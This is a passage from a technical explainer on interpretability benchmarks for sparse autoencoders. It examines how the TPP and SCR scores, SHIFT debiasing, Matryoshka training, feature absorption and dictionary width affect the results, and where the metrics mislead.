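The rule used for TPP makes this more likely because it scores latents using only the target probe. Suppose a latent shared by nurses and dentists scores 2.2 for "nurse", and a latent specific to nurses scores 2.0. If only one of them can be ablated, the evaluation ablates the shared latent and damages the dentist probe, even though ablating the other would have affected the nurse probe nearly as much.

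RAVEL, the SAEBench test that edits facts about cities, avoids this by learning which latents to change. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask over the latents on 7,000 examples. Half of the examples train it to change the intended attribute, and half train it to leave the others alone. A similar search could help explain a low TPP score. If it found a set of latents that lowered only the target probe's accuracy, then the original selection caused the low score. If it found no such set, the SAE would be the more likely cause, although a better search might still find one.

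## Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier

SCR uses the same zero-ablation as TPP but measures an improvement instead of a loss. It starts with a probe that should classify people by profession but has learned to rely partly on a misleading attribute, such as gender. The evaluation ablates the latents for gender and measures how much better the probe then identifies professions. This works only if the SAE represents gender and profession with largely separate latents.

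### SHIFT, the manual method

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea as a debiasing method called SHIFT. Most debiasing methods need labelled examples in which the misleading signal and the intended one predict different labels. SHIFT is for cases without such examples, and relies instead on a person's judgement of what each latent represents. One case the researchers had in mind was training advanced language models on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour could predict the training labels equally well.

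To test SHIFT, Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on averaged activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The training biographies were all of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the classifier could learn either signal or a mixture. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. On this set, the classifier's output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

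The researchers then used SAEs at many places in the model to estimate how much each latent contributed to the classifier's performance on the training biographies, and found 67 latents with a large effect. For each, they looked at the web texts that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose predicted probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to the task, including one that activates on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept the other 12, including one for "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

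These are test-set accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the worst-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
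| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A little algebra shows where the improvement came from. Let $a$ be the classifier's profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $c$ its profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the first two groups, an output that matches the profession also matches the gender. In the other two, it matches exactly one of them. The accuracies on the whole test set are therefore

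$$A_{\text{prof}} = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{gender}} = \frac{a + (1 - c)}{2}.$$

Solving for $a$ and $c$ with the figures in the table gives $a$ = 99.3% and $c$ = 24.5% for the original classifier, and $a$ = 92.5% and $c$ = 84.5% after SHIFT. The ablation corrected most of the errors on female professors and male nurses but introduced some on the groups the classifier was trained on.

Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements of relevance were highly informative, since they did as well as a selection based on gender labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both selections took 55 latents from the same 67 and so must share at least 43. Worst-group accuracy is better evidence for the human selection, which reached 76.0% against 62.9% for the label-based one. The comparison with neurons also supports the use of SAEs. The researchers couldn't interpret the neurons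 well enough to apply SHIFT to them, and even selecting neurons by gender labels gave an accuracy of only 75.5%.

### An easier way to pass the same test

The biographies may be too easy a test. In the LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, researchers repeated the experiment but ablated only the 10 latents in the SAE for the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. Profession accuracy reached 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55 latents. They also tried a method without SAEs, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training new probes. A probe on layer 1 reached 93.7%, and one on layer 4, where the original classifier had read its activations, reached 86.5%.

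Single words apparently convey most of the gender information in these biographies, so SHIFT may have succeeded by doing roughly what word deletion does. If so, its success is little evidence that it can remove concepts the model has to infer from a whole passage. The post criticizes the dataset, not SHIFT itself. One commenter pointed out that a person using SHIFT can discover a misleading signal nobody had suspected, whereas someone deleting words has to know what to delete. The commenter also saw very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, because ablating latents outside the embeddings had helped too. In the repeated experiment, ablating only those latents gave a profession accuracy of 84% overall but only 58.5% for the worst group.

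*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that ablating selected latents in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, reduced bias without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. The best way to select the latents depended on the kind of bias. Selecting them by attribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but for bias related to education it made the overall bias worse, and selecting them by correlation was more effective.

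### From SHIFT to an automatic score

SCR turns SHIFT into a score by automating the choice of latents, which a person makes in SHIFT. As in SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues train a biased probe on texts where two attributes always occur together. They then ablate the top N latents for the misleading attribute and measure how accurately the probe predicts the intended attribute on balanced data. They ablate at the layer the probe reads, so they need only one SAE.

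There are two ways to choose the latents. The first, which stays close to SHIFT, ranks latents by their attribution to the biased probe, then uses the language-model judge to keep only those unrelated to the intended attribute. The second, which SAEBench uses, ranks them by their attribution to a separate probe trained to detect the misleading attribute.

Unlike SHIFT, the second method requires gender-labeled texts in which gender and profession vary separately, which are used to train the second probe. A researcher who has such texts could train an unbiased classifier directly, so the method lacks SHIFT's usefulness for debiasing. SCR is therefore a way to compare SAEs, and a high score doesn't show that anyone could find and remove an unknown bias.

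The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy for the intended attribute before the ablation, and $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended attribute. Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 0.72 before the ablation and 0.91 after it, and the oracle has 0.95. Then

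$$\text{SCR} = \frac{0.91 - 0.72}{0.95 - 0.72} = \frac{0.19}{0.23} \approx 0.83.$$

A score of 0 means that the ablation did not improve the biased probe, and a score of 1 means that the probe now performs as well as the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation makes the probe worse, for example because the latents for gender also carry information about profession. It can slightly exceed 1 if the probe does better than the oracle after the ablation.

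A less accurate oracle raises the score. In the example, an oracle of 0.93 instead of 0.95 would raise it from 0.83 to 0.90. This doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs on one pair of professions, since they all share a baseline and oracle. But SCR averages over several pairs, and pairs with a small gap between baseline and oracle have more influence on the average. One percentage point of accuracy changes the score by about 0.04 when the gap is 0.23, and by about 0.11 when the gap is 0.09.

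SCR also omits SHIFT's optional retraining, and this omission can penalise an SAE that separates the attributes perfectly. Suppose a biased probe has a constant term of −5, and outputs above zero mean "nurse". A "nurse" latent adds 4 to the output for nurses, and a "female" latent adds 6 for women. The outputs are 5 for female nurses, 1 for female professors, −1 for male nurses and −5 for male professors, so the profession accuracy is 0.5. Ablating the "female" latent leaves −1 for every nurse and −5 for every professor. The outputs now depend only on profession, but the probe classifies everyone as a professor because they are all below zero, so the accuracy is still 0.5 and the score is 0.

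Moving the threshold to −3 would make every classification correct. Retraining can do this, which may partly explain why it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1% in the SHIFT experiment. The shift is smaller if the SAE also has "male" latents that lower the output on men, because the effects of ablating both kinds partly cancel. In Chanin's artificial data, where a feature is either present or absent, the shift may have contributed to the low SCR score of the SAE with perfect latents.

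### The 2024 results

Karvonen and colleagues tested SCR on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the best accuracies they obtained with any SAE, so a typical SAE would have done worse.

| Model | Professions | Attribute removed | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.77 → 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.53 |
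| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.94 |

On Pythia-70M, the best ablations lowered gender accuracy to near chance and raised profession accuracy to about 0.9. This is strong evidence that, at least in this dataset, a small set of latents can hold most of the gender information a probe uses.

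The researchers also repeated the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses with different SAEs. Ablating latents in a single TopK SAE on layer 4 gave a profession accuracy of 90%, slightly above the 88% from 16 Standard SAEs covering the embeddings and three sites in each of five layers. Standard SAEs on the residual stream of layers 3 and 4, a closer comparison, reached 79%. For gender in Pythia-70M, then, a better SAE could make up for having fewer places to intervene.

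The unedited probe had an accuracy of 59% in this experiment, but the table gives 72% for the same model and professions. The two probes were presumably trained differently. The starting accuracy affects how much accuracy there is to recover, even with the same SAE.

### When the probe prefers the intended signal

On Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe relied mostly on profession. Removing gender could have improved it only a little, because its profession accuracy on professors and nurses was already 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They treated gender as the intended attribute, ablated the profession latents, and measured how much gender classification improved.

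The reversal is legitimate for comparing SAEs, since an SAE that separates gender from profession should allow either to be removed. But a high score on Pythia-70M shows that the SAE can remove gender from a profession classifier, while a high score on Gemma-2-2B shows that it can remove profession from a gender classifier. An SAE might do one well and the other badly, for example if it has a few clean latents for gender but spreads each profession over hundreds. Scores for SAEs on the two models are therefore not directly comparable, and the Gemma-2-2B results are not evidence that SAEs can remove gender bias from that model's classifiers.

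The balance between the signals also depends on the probe's training settings. With a large batch size, the probe on Gemma-2-2B predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy, so it had barely learned gender. A smaller batch size produced a more even mixture of the two signals. A high learning rate made the strength and direction of the correlation vary.

The probe must have learned something about both profession and gender, because ablation can only remove information. If it has learned only one of them, removing that signal leaves it with nothing useful, however good the SAE is. There is also a trade-off between the two signals. The formulas for $A_{\text{prof}}$ and $A_{\text{gender}}$ add up to $a + 0.5$, so the two accuracies can't average more than 0.75.

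Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by using a batch size of 16 and choosing pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 0.6 on both attributes. These choices make differences between SAEs easier to see, but the resulting tasks suit particular models and probe settings. They later expanded the set to eight pairs in SAEBench, four from Bias in Bios and four from the Amazon reviews, where the misleading attribute is whether the review is positive or negative. They don't explain which attribute they remove when a probe relies mainly on the intended one.

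### How SCR and TPP differ

SCR requires texts with two labels, such as profession and gender, so that a researcher can make the labels coincide in the training set and vary separately in the test set. Few datasets have suitable pairs of labels. TPP needs only one label per text. However, SCR scores can be compared with an oracle, which is a more natural reference point than TPP's practical ceiling near 0.5.

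TPP has separate terms for completeness and selectivity, but SCR combines both in one accuracy. If profession accuracy barely rises, the ablation may have left most of the gender information in place, or it may have removed it but damaged the profession information too. The biased probe's gender accuracy after the ablation would help tell these cases apart, but SCR doesn't include it.

TPP and SCR also test different kinds of separation. TPP tests whether an SAE separates classes of one kind, such as nurses and attorneys, while SCR tests whether it separates two attributes that can apply to the same person. An SAE can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that for every profession, an SAE has one latent for its women and another for its men. Ablating the two latents for nurses removes "nurse" without affecting other professions, so TPP is high. But no latent represents gender alone.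 Removing gender from a probe for nurses and professors requires ablating latents that also represent profession, so SCR is low.

An SAE could also score high on SCR and low on TPP if it had clean latents for "male" and "female" but only one latent for all medical professions and another for all office jobs. Removing gender would leave the distinction between professors and nurses intact, so SCR would be high. TPP would be low on a set of classes such as nurse, dentist, attorney and accountant, because ablating the latent for one class would damage the probe for another.

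Real SAEs show signs of a similar disagreement. In the 2024 experiments, SCR on Gemma-2-2B peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100, and Karvonen and colleagues reported that the best sparsity for TPP was significantly different. In SAEBench, SAEs with an L0 above 400 scored better on TPP but not on SCR. The researchers suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which could make the concepts harder to separate. This might explain the TPP result, but not why the two scores differ, because the same mixing should also lower SCR.

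TPP and SCR results differed most clearly for the SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with random weights, which scored higher than the trained model's SAEs on TPP but much lower on SCR. This may be because SCR rises only if the ablation makes a probe more accurate, which is less likely to happen by accident than damage to a weak probe. However, Karvonen and colleagues' caution about comparing different models also applies to SCR.

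## How architecture and dictionary size change the scores

Researchers have used TPP and SCR mainly to rank types of SAE. In a 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues compared Standard, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents per concept. TopK and JumpReLU clearly beat Standard on both scores. They also reconstruct activations better at equal L0, so this result mostly confirmed the ranking from that older comparison.

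In SAEBench, the two kinds of ranking disagreed. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, the five described earlier plus Gated SAEs (which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires) and P-anneal SAEs (whose sparsity penalty gradually comes to resemble a count of active latents). They trained each type at three widths, the largest with 65,000 latents, and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained all the SAEs for a given model on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

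Among the 65,000-latent SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But Matryoshka SAEs had the best TPP and SCR scores at the usual L0 and ReLU SAEs had the worst, with the five types in between often hard to tell apart. Karvonen and colleagues reported a Matryoshka lead of 30 to 40% on SCR and feature absorption. The lead was clearest at 65,000 latents, might shrink or vanish at smaller widths, and often disappeared at an L0 above 200.

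A ranking of SAE types also reflects how the SAEs were trained. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than the other types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They think the earlier result came from latents that never fired.

### How a wider dictionary scatters a concept

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of absorption from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent specific to that name fired instead.

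To see why training leads there, suppose the activation on "Lily" has 3 units along a "female" direction and 4 units along a perpendicular "Lily" direction.

1. A small dictionary has no latent to spare for one name. Its "female" latent fires at 3, and the other 4 units remain as reconstruction error.
2. A larger dictionary adds a "Lily" latent that fires at 4. The reconstruction is now exact, with two active latents and an L1 penalty of 7.
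3. The decoder vector of the "Lily" latent then rotates until it has a component of 0.6 along "female" and 0.8 along "Lily". Firing at 5, it reconstructs the activation alone, and the "female" latent can stay silent. The penalty falls from 7 to 5.

The third step is absorption. If every female word gets its own latent this way, the general latent no longer fires. This is called feature splitting, and the concept's direction then remains only as a component of many specific decoder vectors. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment that compared an SAE with one twice its size. Only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts, and the rest represented the smaller SAE's concepts more sparsely.

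Both processes can lower SCR. Ablating the "female" latent leaves 3 units of gender on every "Lily", and removing them uses one of the N ablations on a single name.

An autoencoder can score low even if every latent is pure. Suppose the nurse probe outputs 4 on nurses and −4 on everyone else, and 40 latents that fire only on nurses supply the 8-unit difference. With N = 10, the ablation removes a quarter of these latents. If all 40 fire on every nurse and contribute equally, the output on nurses falls from 4 to 2, no classification changes, and the target drop is 0. If each latent instead fires on a different fortieth of the nurses and supplies all 8 units there, the probe misclassifies a quarter of the nurses. Nurses are half the test set, so the target drop is 0.125.

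An SAE that held the same concept in 10 latents would produce a drop of 0.5. All the SAEs in this example are perfectly selective and differ only in completeness. Scattering the concept across latents is a fault if a researcher wants a short list of latents to inspect, but the resulting low score is misleading if the researcher wants to know whether latents mix concepts.

### Nested dictionaries

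Matryoshka training counters absorption by making the first latents reconstruct the activation without help from later ones. It fixes or samples a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and adds up their reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

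The last term is an auxiliary loss taken from the TopK SAE. A limit on the number of active latents keeps the SAE sparse.

Suppose the "female" latent belongs to a small dictionary and the "Lily" latent only to a larger one that contains it. If both fire on "Lily", the small dictionary misses 4 units, for an error of 16, and the large one has no error. If the "Lily" latent instead absorbs the "female" concept, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 3² + 4² = 25. Absorption therefore adds 9 to the loss, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing. The incentive to absorb is weaker but remains, because absorption still frees an active latent for use elsewhere. The loss also does not discourage absorption when the general and specific latents enter at the same dictionary size.

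Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which specific features occur only together with a general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent did not fire whenever a specific one did, but the Matryoshka SAE's general latent kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder vectors also closely matched the true features.

This is good evidence that nesting reduces absorption. The evidence that reduced absorption causes the higher TPP and SCR scores is weaker, and Karvonen and colleagues offer the link between splitting and the scores as a hypothesis. Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both the Matryoshka paper and the paper that introduced the scores, so the architecture's success on the scores does not independently validate the architecture or the scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same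 useful features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

### The dispute over width

In SAEBench, SCR at a fixed N fell as dictionary size increased for most SAE types, but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also saw SCR and TPP fall with dictionary size in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have between 16,000 and a million latents.

One explanation is that ablating a fixed number of latents (N) removes a smaller share of a larger SAE. Twenty latents are about 0.12% of a dictionary of 16,000 but only 0.03% of one of 65,000. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues called the advantage of small SAEs "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason, though they still saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs when they allowed up to 500 ablated latents. In the later paper, they argue that the smaller share can't be the whole explanation, because SCR also fell as dictionary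 size rose from 16,000 to 65,000 latents when they varied N from 5 to 500. They suspect splitting or absorption instead.

Their check shows that the decline isn't limited to N = 20, but it doesn't equalise the share of latents ablated. Each comparison uses the same N at both widths, so the share ablated in the wider SAE is always a quarter of the share ablated in the narrower one. Comparing N = 5 at 16,000 latents with N = 20 at 65,000 would hold the share constant, and SAEBench includes both settings.

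The share of the dictionary may also be the wrong quantity to hold constant. SAEs of different widths had the same target L0, so a wider one doesn't use more latents per token. If all its extra latents represented new concepts, gender would still occupy the same few latents, and the same N would remove them. A fixed N puts a wider SAE at a disadvantage only if gender itself occupies more latents, which is what splitting means, so the two explanations are largely the same.

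It is unclear whether a wider SAE just has more gender latents or whether those latents are also more entangled with other concepts. If it just has more, it should match the narrower SAE's score at a larger N. The decline in scores at large N is evidence against this, although comparisons at N = 500 are less consistent than at smaller N.

Two other facts complicate the splitting explanation. First, the plot of SCR against N shows that ReLU SAEs also improve with width, although they have no nesting and the most absorption. Their scores started lowest, so they may have had little room to fall. Second, every SAE was trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones may have been further from fully trained.

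### A smaller language model

The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, and the patterns for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differed substantially from those on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model. Their tests rely on the model robustly representing concepts such as professions and demographics, which a small model probably does less well. They therefore based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

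The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because SCR had worked well in 2024 on the even smaller Pythia-70M. Perhaps Pythia-160M has less of the hierarchy of general and specific concepts that nesting preserves. Either way, the Matryoshka result on the SAEBench suite is based on one layer of one language model.

### Compressed models and models trained on their own output

Later studies have used the scores to ask whether an SAE still works after its language model changes. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward parts of Gemma-2-2B, a form of compression known as pruning. They then compared a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the original model, two pruned copies of that SAE, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model. These are their results for the residual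 stream at layer 12:

| SAE | L0 | SCR, N = 20 | TPP, N = 20 | Target drop, N = 500 | Drop of other probes, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 0.304 | 0.046 | 0.412 | 0.016 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 89 | 0.306 | 0.047 | 0.420 | 0.018 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 87 | 0.269 | 0.041 | 0.387 | 0.017 |
| New | 4,659 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.423 | 0.070 |

Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining an SAE for a compressed model may be unnecessary, but their comparison is weak because the new SAE is not sparse in any useful sense. The L0 column lists about 4,659 active latents per token, twice the number of entries in the activation vector. The new SAE's low scores show that this training run failed, and a properly sparse SAE trained on the pruned model might have beaten the original. Splitting TPP into its two terms still shows that, at N = 500, the new SAE damages the target probes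 as much as the original does but the other probes four times as much.

The study also fills a gap in the description of SCR. If the biased probe starts out less accurate on profession than on gender, the evaluation ablates gender latents; otherwise it ablates profession latents. The original SAE's scores in the two directions change with N in very different ways:

| N | Gender latents ablated | Profession latents ablated |
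|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.234 |
| 20 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.406 |
| 500 | 0.126 | 0.343 |

Ablating gender works best with about 10 latents and ablating profession with about 100, as one would expect if the SAE holds gender in a few latents and spreads professions over many. (The averages include the Amazon reviews, with sentiment in place of gender and product category in place of profession.) The two scores are almost equal at N = 20, so the difference isn't visible there. Because the best N depends on the concept, no single N can give a fair comparison of widths for both kinds.

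In a follow-up, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) kept the SAEs fixed and varied the pruning method. They report that methods that use the model's activations preserve SAE behaviour much better than deleting the smallest weights, and that SAE behaviour degrades most in the middle layers. They argue that if pruning preserves reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP, every standard SAE-based analysis carries over to the pruned model. This claim is too strong, since SCR and TPP cover only a handful of professions and product categories. They also chose N = 10 partly because it separated the pruning methods most clearly, which could exaggerate the differences.

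Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text produced by the previous one. They also trained a control series on the same amount of real text. For each score, they subtracted the self-trained model's result from its control's result and called the difference damage.

On Pythia-160M, SCR damage appeared for most values of N in the fifth generation, and fine-tuning the SAE on the new activations did not reliably repair it. TPP damage stayed near zero or changed sign. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR damage appeared in later generations and was generally larger in deeper layers, while TPP damage again had no clear pattern.

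The SCR result on Pythia-160M fits another finding of the study. Classifiers did worse on the self-trained model when they used only the top few latents, but not when they used all of them. The information was still present but spread over more latents, so ablating a fixed number would remove less of it. TPP may not show this because its scores at small N are often already close to zero and have little room to fall. However, each series had only one training run, and the clearest damage occurred on the model for which Karvonen and colleagues had doubted that such tests work.

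## When a high score does not mean clean separation

TPP subtracts the other probes' mean accuracy drop from the target probes' mean drop, so very different pairs of drops can produce similar scores. A less selective SAE can even score higher. Suppose that ablation in SAE A lowers the target probes' mean accuracy by 0.10 and leaves the other probes' accuracy unchanged, which gives a TPP of 0.10. If ablation in SAE B lowers the target probes' mean accuracy by 0.40 and the other probes' by 0.20, SAE B is much less selective but has a TPP of 0.20.

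### A difference between two drops

Let $T$ be the mean target drop, $O$ the mean drop of the other probes, and $r = O/T$ the leakage, meaning the damage to other concepts per unit of intended damage. Then

$$\text{TPP} = T - O = T\,(1 - r).$$

The leakage is 0 for SAE A and 0.5 for SAE B. An SAE with a leakage of 0.5 outranks a perfectly selective one whenever it damages the target probes more than twice as much.

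This ranking is partly justified, because TPP is meant to measure completeness as well as selectivity, and a target drop of 0.10 means that ablating SAE A's chosen latents left most of the concept in place. But the formula gives equal weight to a point of target damage and a point of average damage elsewhere, and a researcher who wants to edit one concept safely would probably weigh them differently.

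In real results, too, similar scores can come with very different leakage. In the run on Hugging Face, the two datasets had almost the same TPP score at N = 20, but the leakage was 0.74 on Bias in Bios and 0.17 on the Amazon reviews.

Averaging over the other probes can also hide a large drop in one of them. In another invented case, ablating one class's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe and a neighbouring class's probe by 0.40 each, while three unrelated probes lose nothing. The mean drop of the other probes is 0.10, so the class contributes 0.30 to the score, although its latents don't separate the class from its neighbour at all. With eight unrelated classes instead of three, the contribution would be 0.36. Adding unrelated classes can therefore raise the score without any change to the SAE.

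Readers can easily overlook such damage if they look only at the final score. Gupte and colleagues explain TPP with an example in which ablating the latents for books lowers the electronics probe's accuracy by 5 percentage points and the home supplies probe's by 1, yet they conclude that these latents "only hurt Book classification".

### Ratios and matched damage

Ranking SAEs by leakage would put SAE A first, but leakage does not measure completeness. If an SAE spreads a concept over hundreds of latents, ablating a few of them could lower the target probe's accuracy by only 0.01 and leave the other probes unchanged, which would give a perfect leakage of 0. The ratio is also unstable when the target drop is small. With 1,000 test texts, a drop of 0.004 on the target probe and 0.002 elsewhere corresponds to four and two additional errors, so two more errors on the target probe would change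 the leakage from 0.50 to 0.33. Many TPP scores at small N come from drops this small.

Another option is to increase N for each SAE until the target probes have lost a set amount of accuracy, such as 0.20, and then compare the accuracy losses of the other probes. The study of compressed models by Gupte and colleagues happens to contain such a comparison. At N = 500, the original SAE and the very dense new one do almost equal damage to the target probes. Their TPP scores, 0.396 and 0.353, differ by about a tenth, but their leakage is 4% and 17%.

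Comparing SAEs at the same accuracy loss on the ablated concept's own probe means the number of latents ablated, N, can no longer be fixed. An SAE that needs 400 latents to reach that loss could tie with one that needs 5, so the researcher would have to report N as well. An SAE that never reaches the set loss would have no score.

SAEBench already does something similar in its unlearning test, but it limits the side effects instead. Karvonen and colleagues keep only the settings that leave accuracy on unrelated questions above 0.99, and among these they take the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions. RAVEL, by contrast, has the same weakness as TPP. Its score is the mean of the success rate $c$ for intended changes and an isolation score. If $s$ is the rate of unwanted changes, so that isolation is $1 - s$, the mean is

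$$\frac{c + (1 - s)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - s}{2},$$

which ranks SAEs by the difference $c - s$. Publishing the two components separately, as SAEBench does for RAVEL, removes much of the ambiguity, and the same would work for TPP.

### Matching the size of the edit

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) object in *The Signs Were Always There* that because TPP is a difference rather than a ratio, it favours whichever method changes the activation more. They compare an SAE with their own training-free method, which represents a concept as a set of entries in the activation vector whose signs are consistent across the concept's tokens.

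A set of signs has no decoder vector to subtract. For each activation, the researchers therefore fit the chosen sign patterns by least squares and subtract the fitted part. They then rescale this edit so that it removes the same fraction of the activation's length as the SAE's ablation does. They tested both methods on Gemma 3-4B, a later Google model, with three datasets and three random seeds:

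| N | Share of length removed | Sign patterns | SAE | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.016 | −0.015 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.000 | 0.019 | −0.018 ± 0.013 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.004 ± 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.015 | 0.013 | +0.002 ± 0.006 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.001 ± 0.009 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.044 | 0.027 | +0.018 ± 0.017 |

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the SAE is better at N = 1 and 2, that the methods are equal from N = 5 to 20, and that sign patterns are better at N = 50. The SAE's advantage at the smallest budgets is reasonably clear. The claim of equality is weaker because all the scores are close to zero. At N = 20, the interval is about −0.010 to +0.008, so either method could be ahead by more than a third of its score. At N = 50, the interval barely excludes zero, and it is computed as if three seeds on the same dataset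 were separate observations.

The scores may be so low because the edits are small. Removing 2% of an activation's length will rarely push a text across a probe's threshold unless the edit points almost exactly along the probe's direction. The result also depends on where the sign patterns come from. When the researchers took them from the model's output matrix instead of the layer they were editing, the sign method trailed by roughly 0.01 to 0.03, which is as large as most of the scores in the table.

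Matching the size of the edits is a useful control, but two edits of equal length can still affect a probe very differently, because only the component along the probe's weight vector changes the probe's output. The table also gives only the difference between the drops, so it doesn't show whether the sign patterns' higher score at N = 50 comes from more target damage or less leakage. The researchers call the removal at that budget "cleaner", but establishing that would require the separate drops.

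### Equal shifts and unequal drops

Because accuracy depends on the threshold, the same shift in a probe's output can cause a large drop or none. Here is a constructed case in which ablating the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's output on nurses by 2 and the dentist probe's output on dentists also by 2:

| Probe | Outputs on five texts of its class | Outputs after ablation | Still correct |
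|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.6, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 | −1.4, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.5 | 1 of 5 |
| Dentist | 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.3, 5.0 | 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.0 | 5 of 5 |

If both probes also classify an equal number of negatives correctly before and after the ablation, the nurse probe's accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the dentist probe's stays at 1.0. With only these two classes, the nurse latents would contribute 0.40 to TPP, as if they were perfectly selective, even though ablating them shifted both probes equally. If the two probes' margins were swapped, the contribution would be −0.40.

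Multiplying a probe's weights and bias by ten changes its outputs but not its classifications, so shifts in two probes' outputs are comparable only relative to each probe's usual distance from the threshold. This distance depends on the probe's training and on how easy the class is to recognise. Using the same probes for every SAE makes comparisons fairer, but a small difference in shift between two SAEs can still produce a large difference in score if many texts' distances from the threshold lie between the two shifts.

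A rough calculation supports the earlier suggestion that weak probes helped raise the TPP scores of the SAEs trained on a random version of Pythia-1B. In the sparse probing tests of Karvonen and colleagues, probes on the activations had an accuracy of 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Suppose each probe's outputs follow two bell curves, one for positives and one for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 and placed symmetrically around the threshold. Lowering the outputs on positives by 0.5 then reduces the accuracy of the 94% probe by about 0.043 and that of the 84% probe by about 0.075, almost twice as much.

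A measure without a fixed threshold, such as the AUC, would avoid this. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. In the constructed case, if every negative scores below −2, the nurse probe's AUC is still 1 after the ablation, because nurses remain perfectly separable from everyone else even though the probe has lost accuracy. But equal shifts in all texts' outputs don't change the AUC, and these shifts matter for a classifier with a fixed threshold.

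### Why a dense SAE can score well

The random-weight SAE that did relatively well on TPP without the language-model judge had about 9,000 active latents per token. With random weights, a latent's input is about as likely to be positive as negative, so ReLU leaves about half of the latents active. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained in their 2024 experiments had 18,432 latents, eight times the number of entries in the activation.

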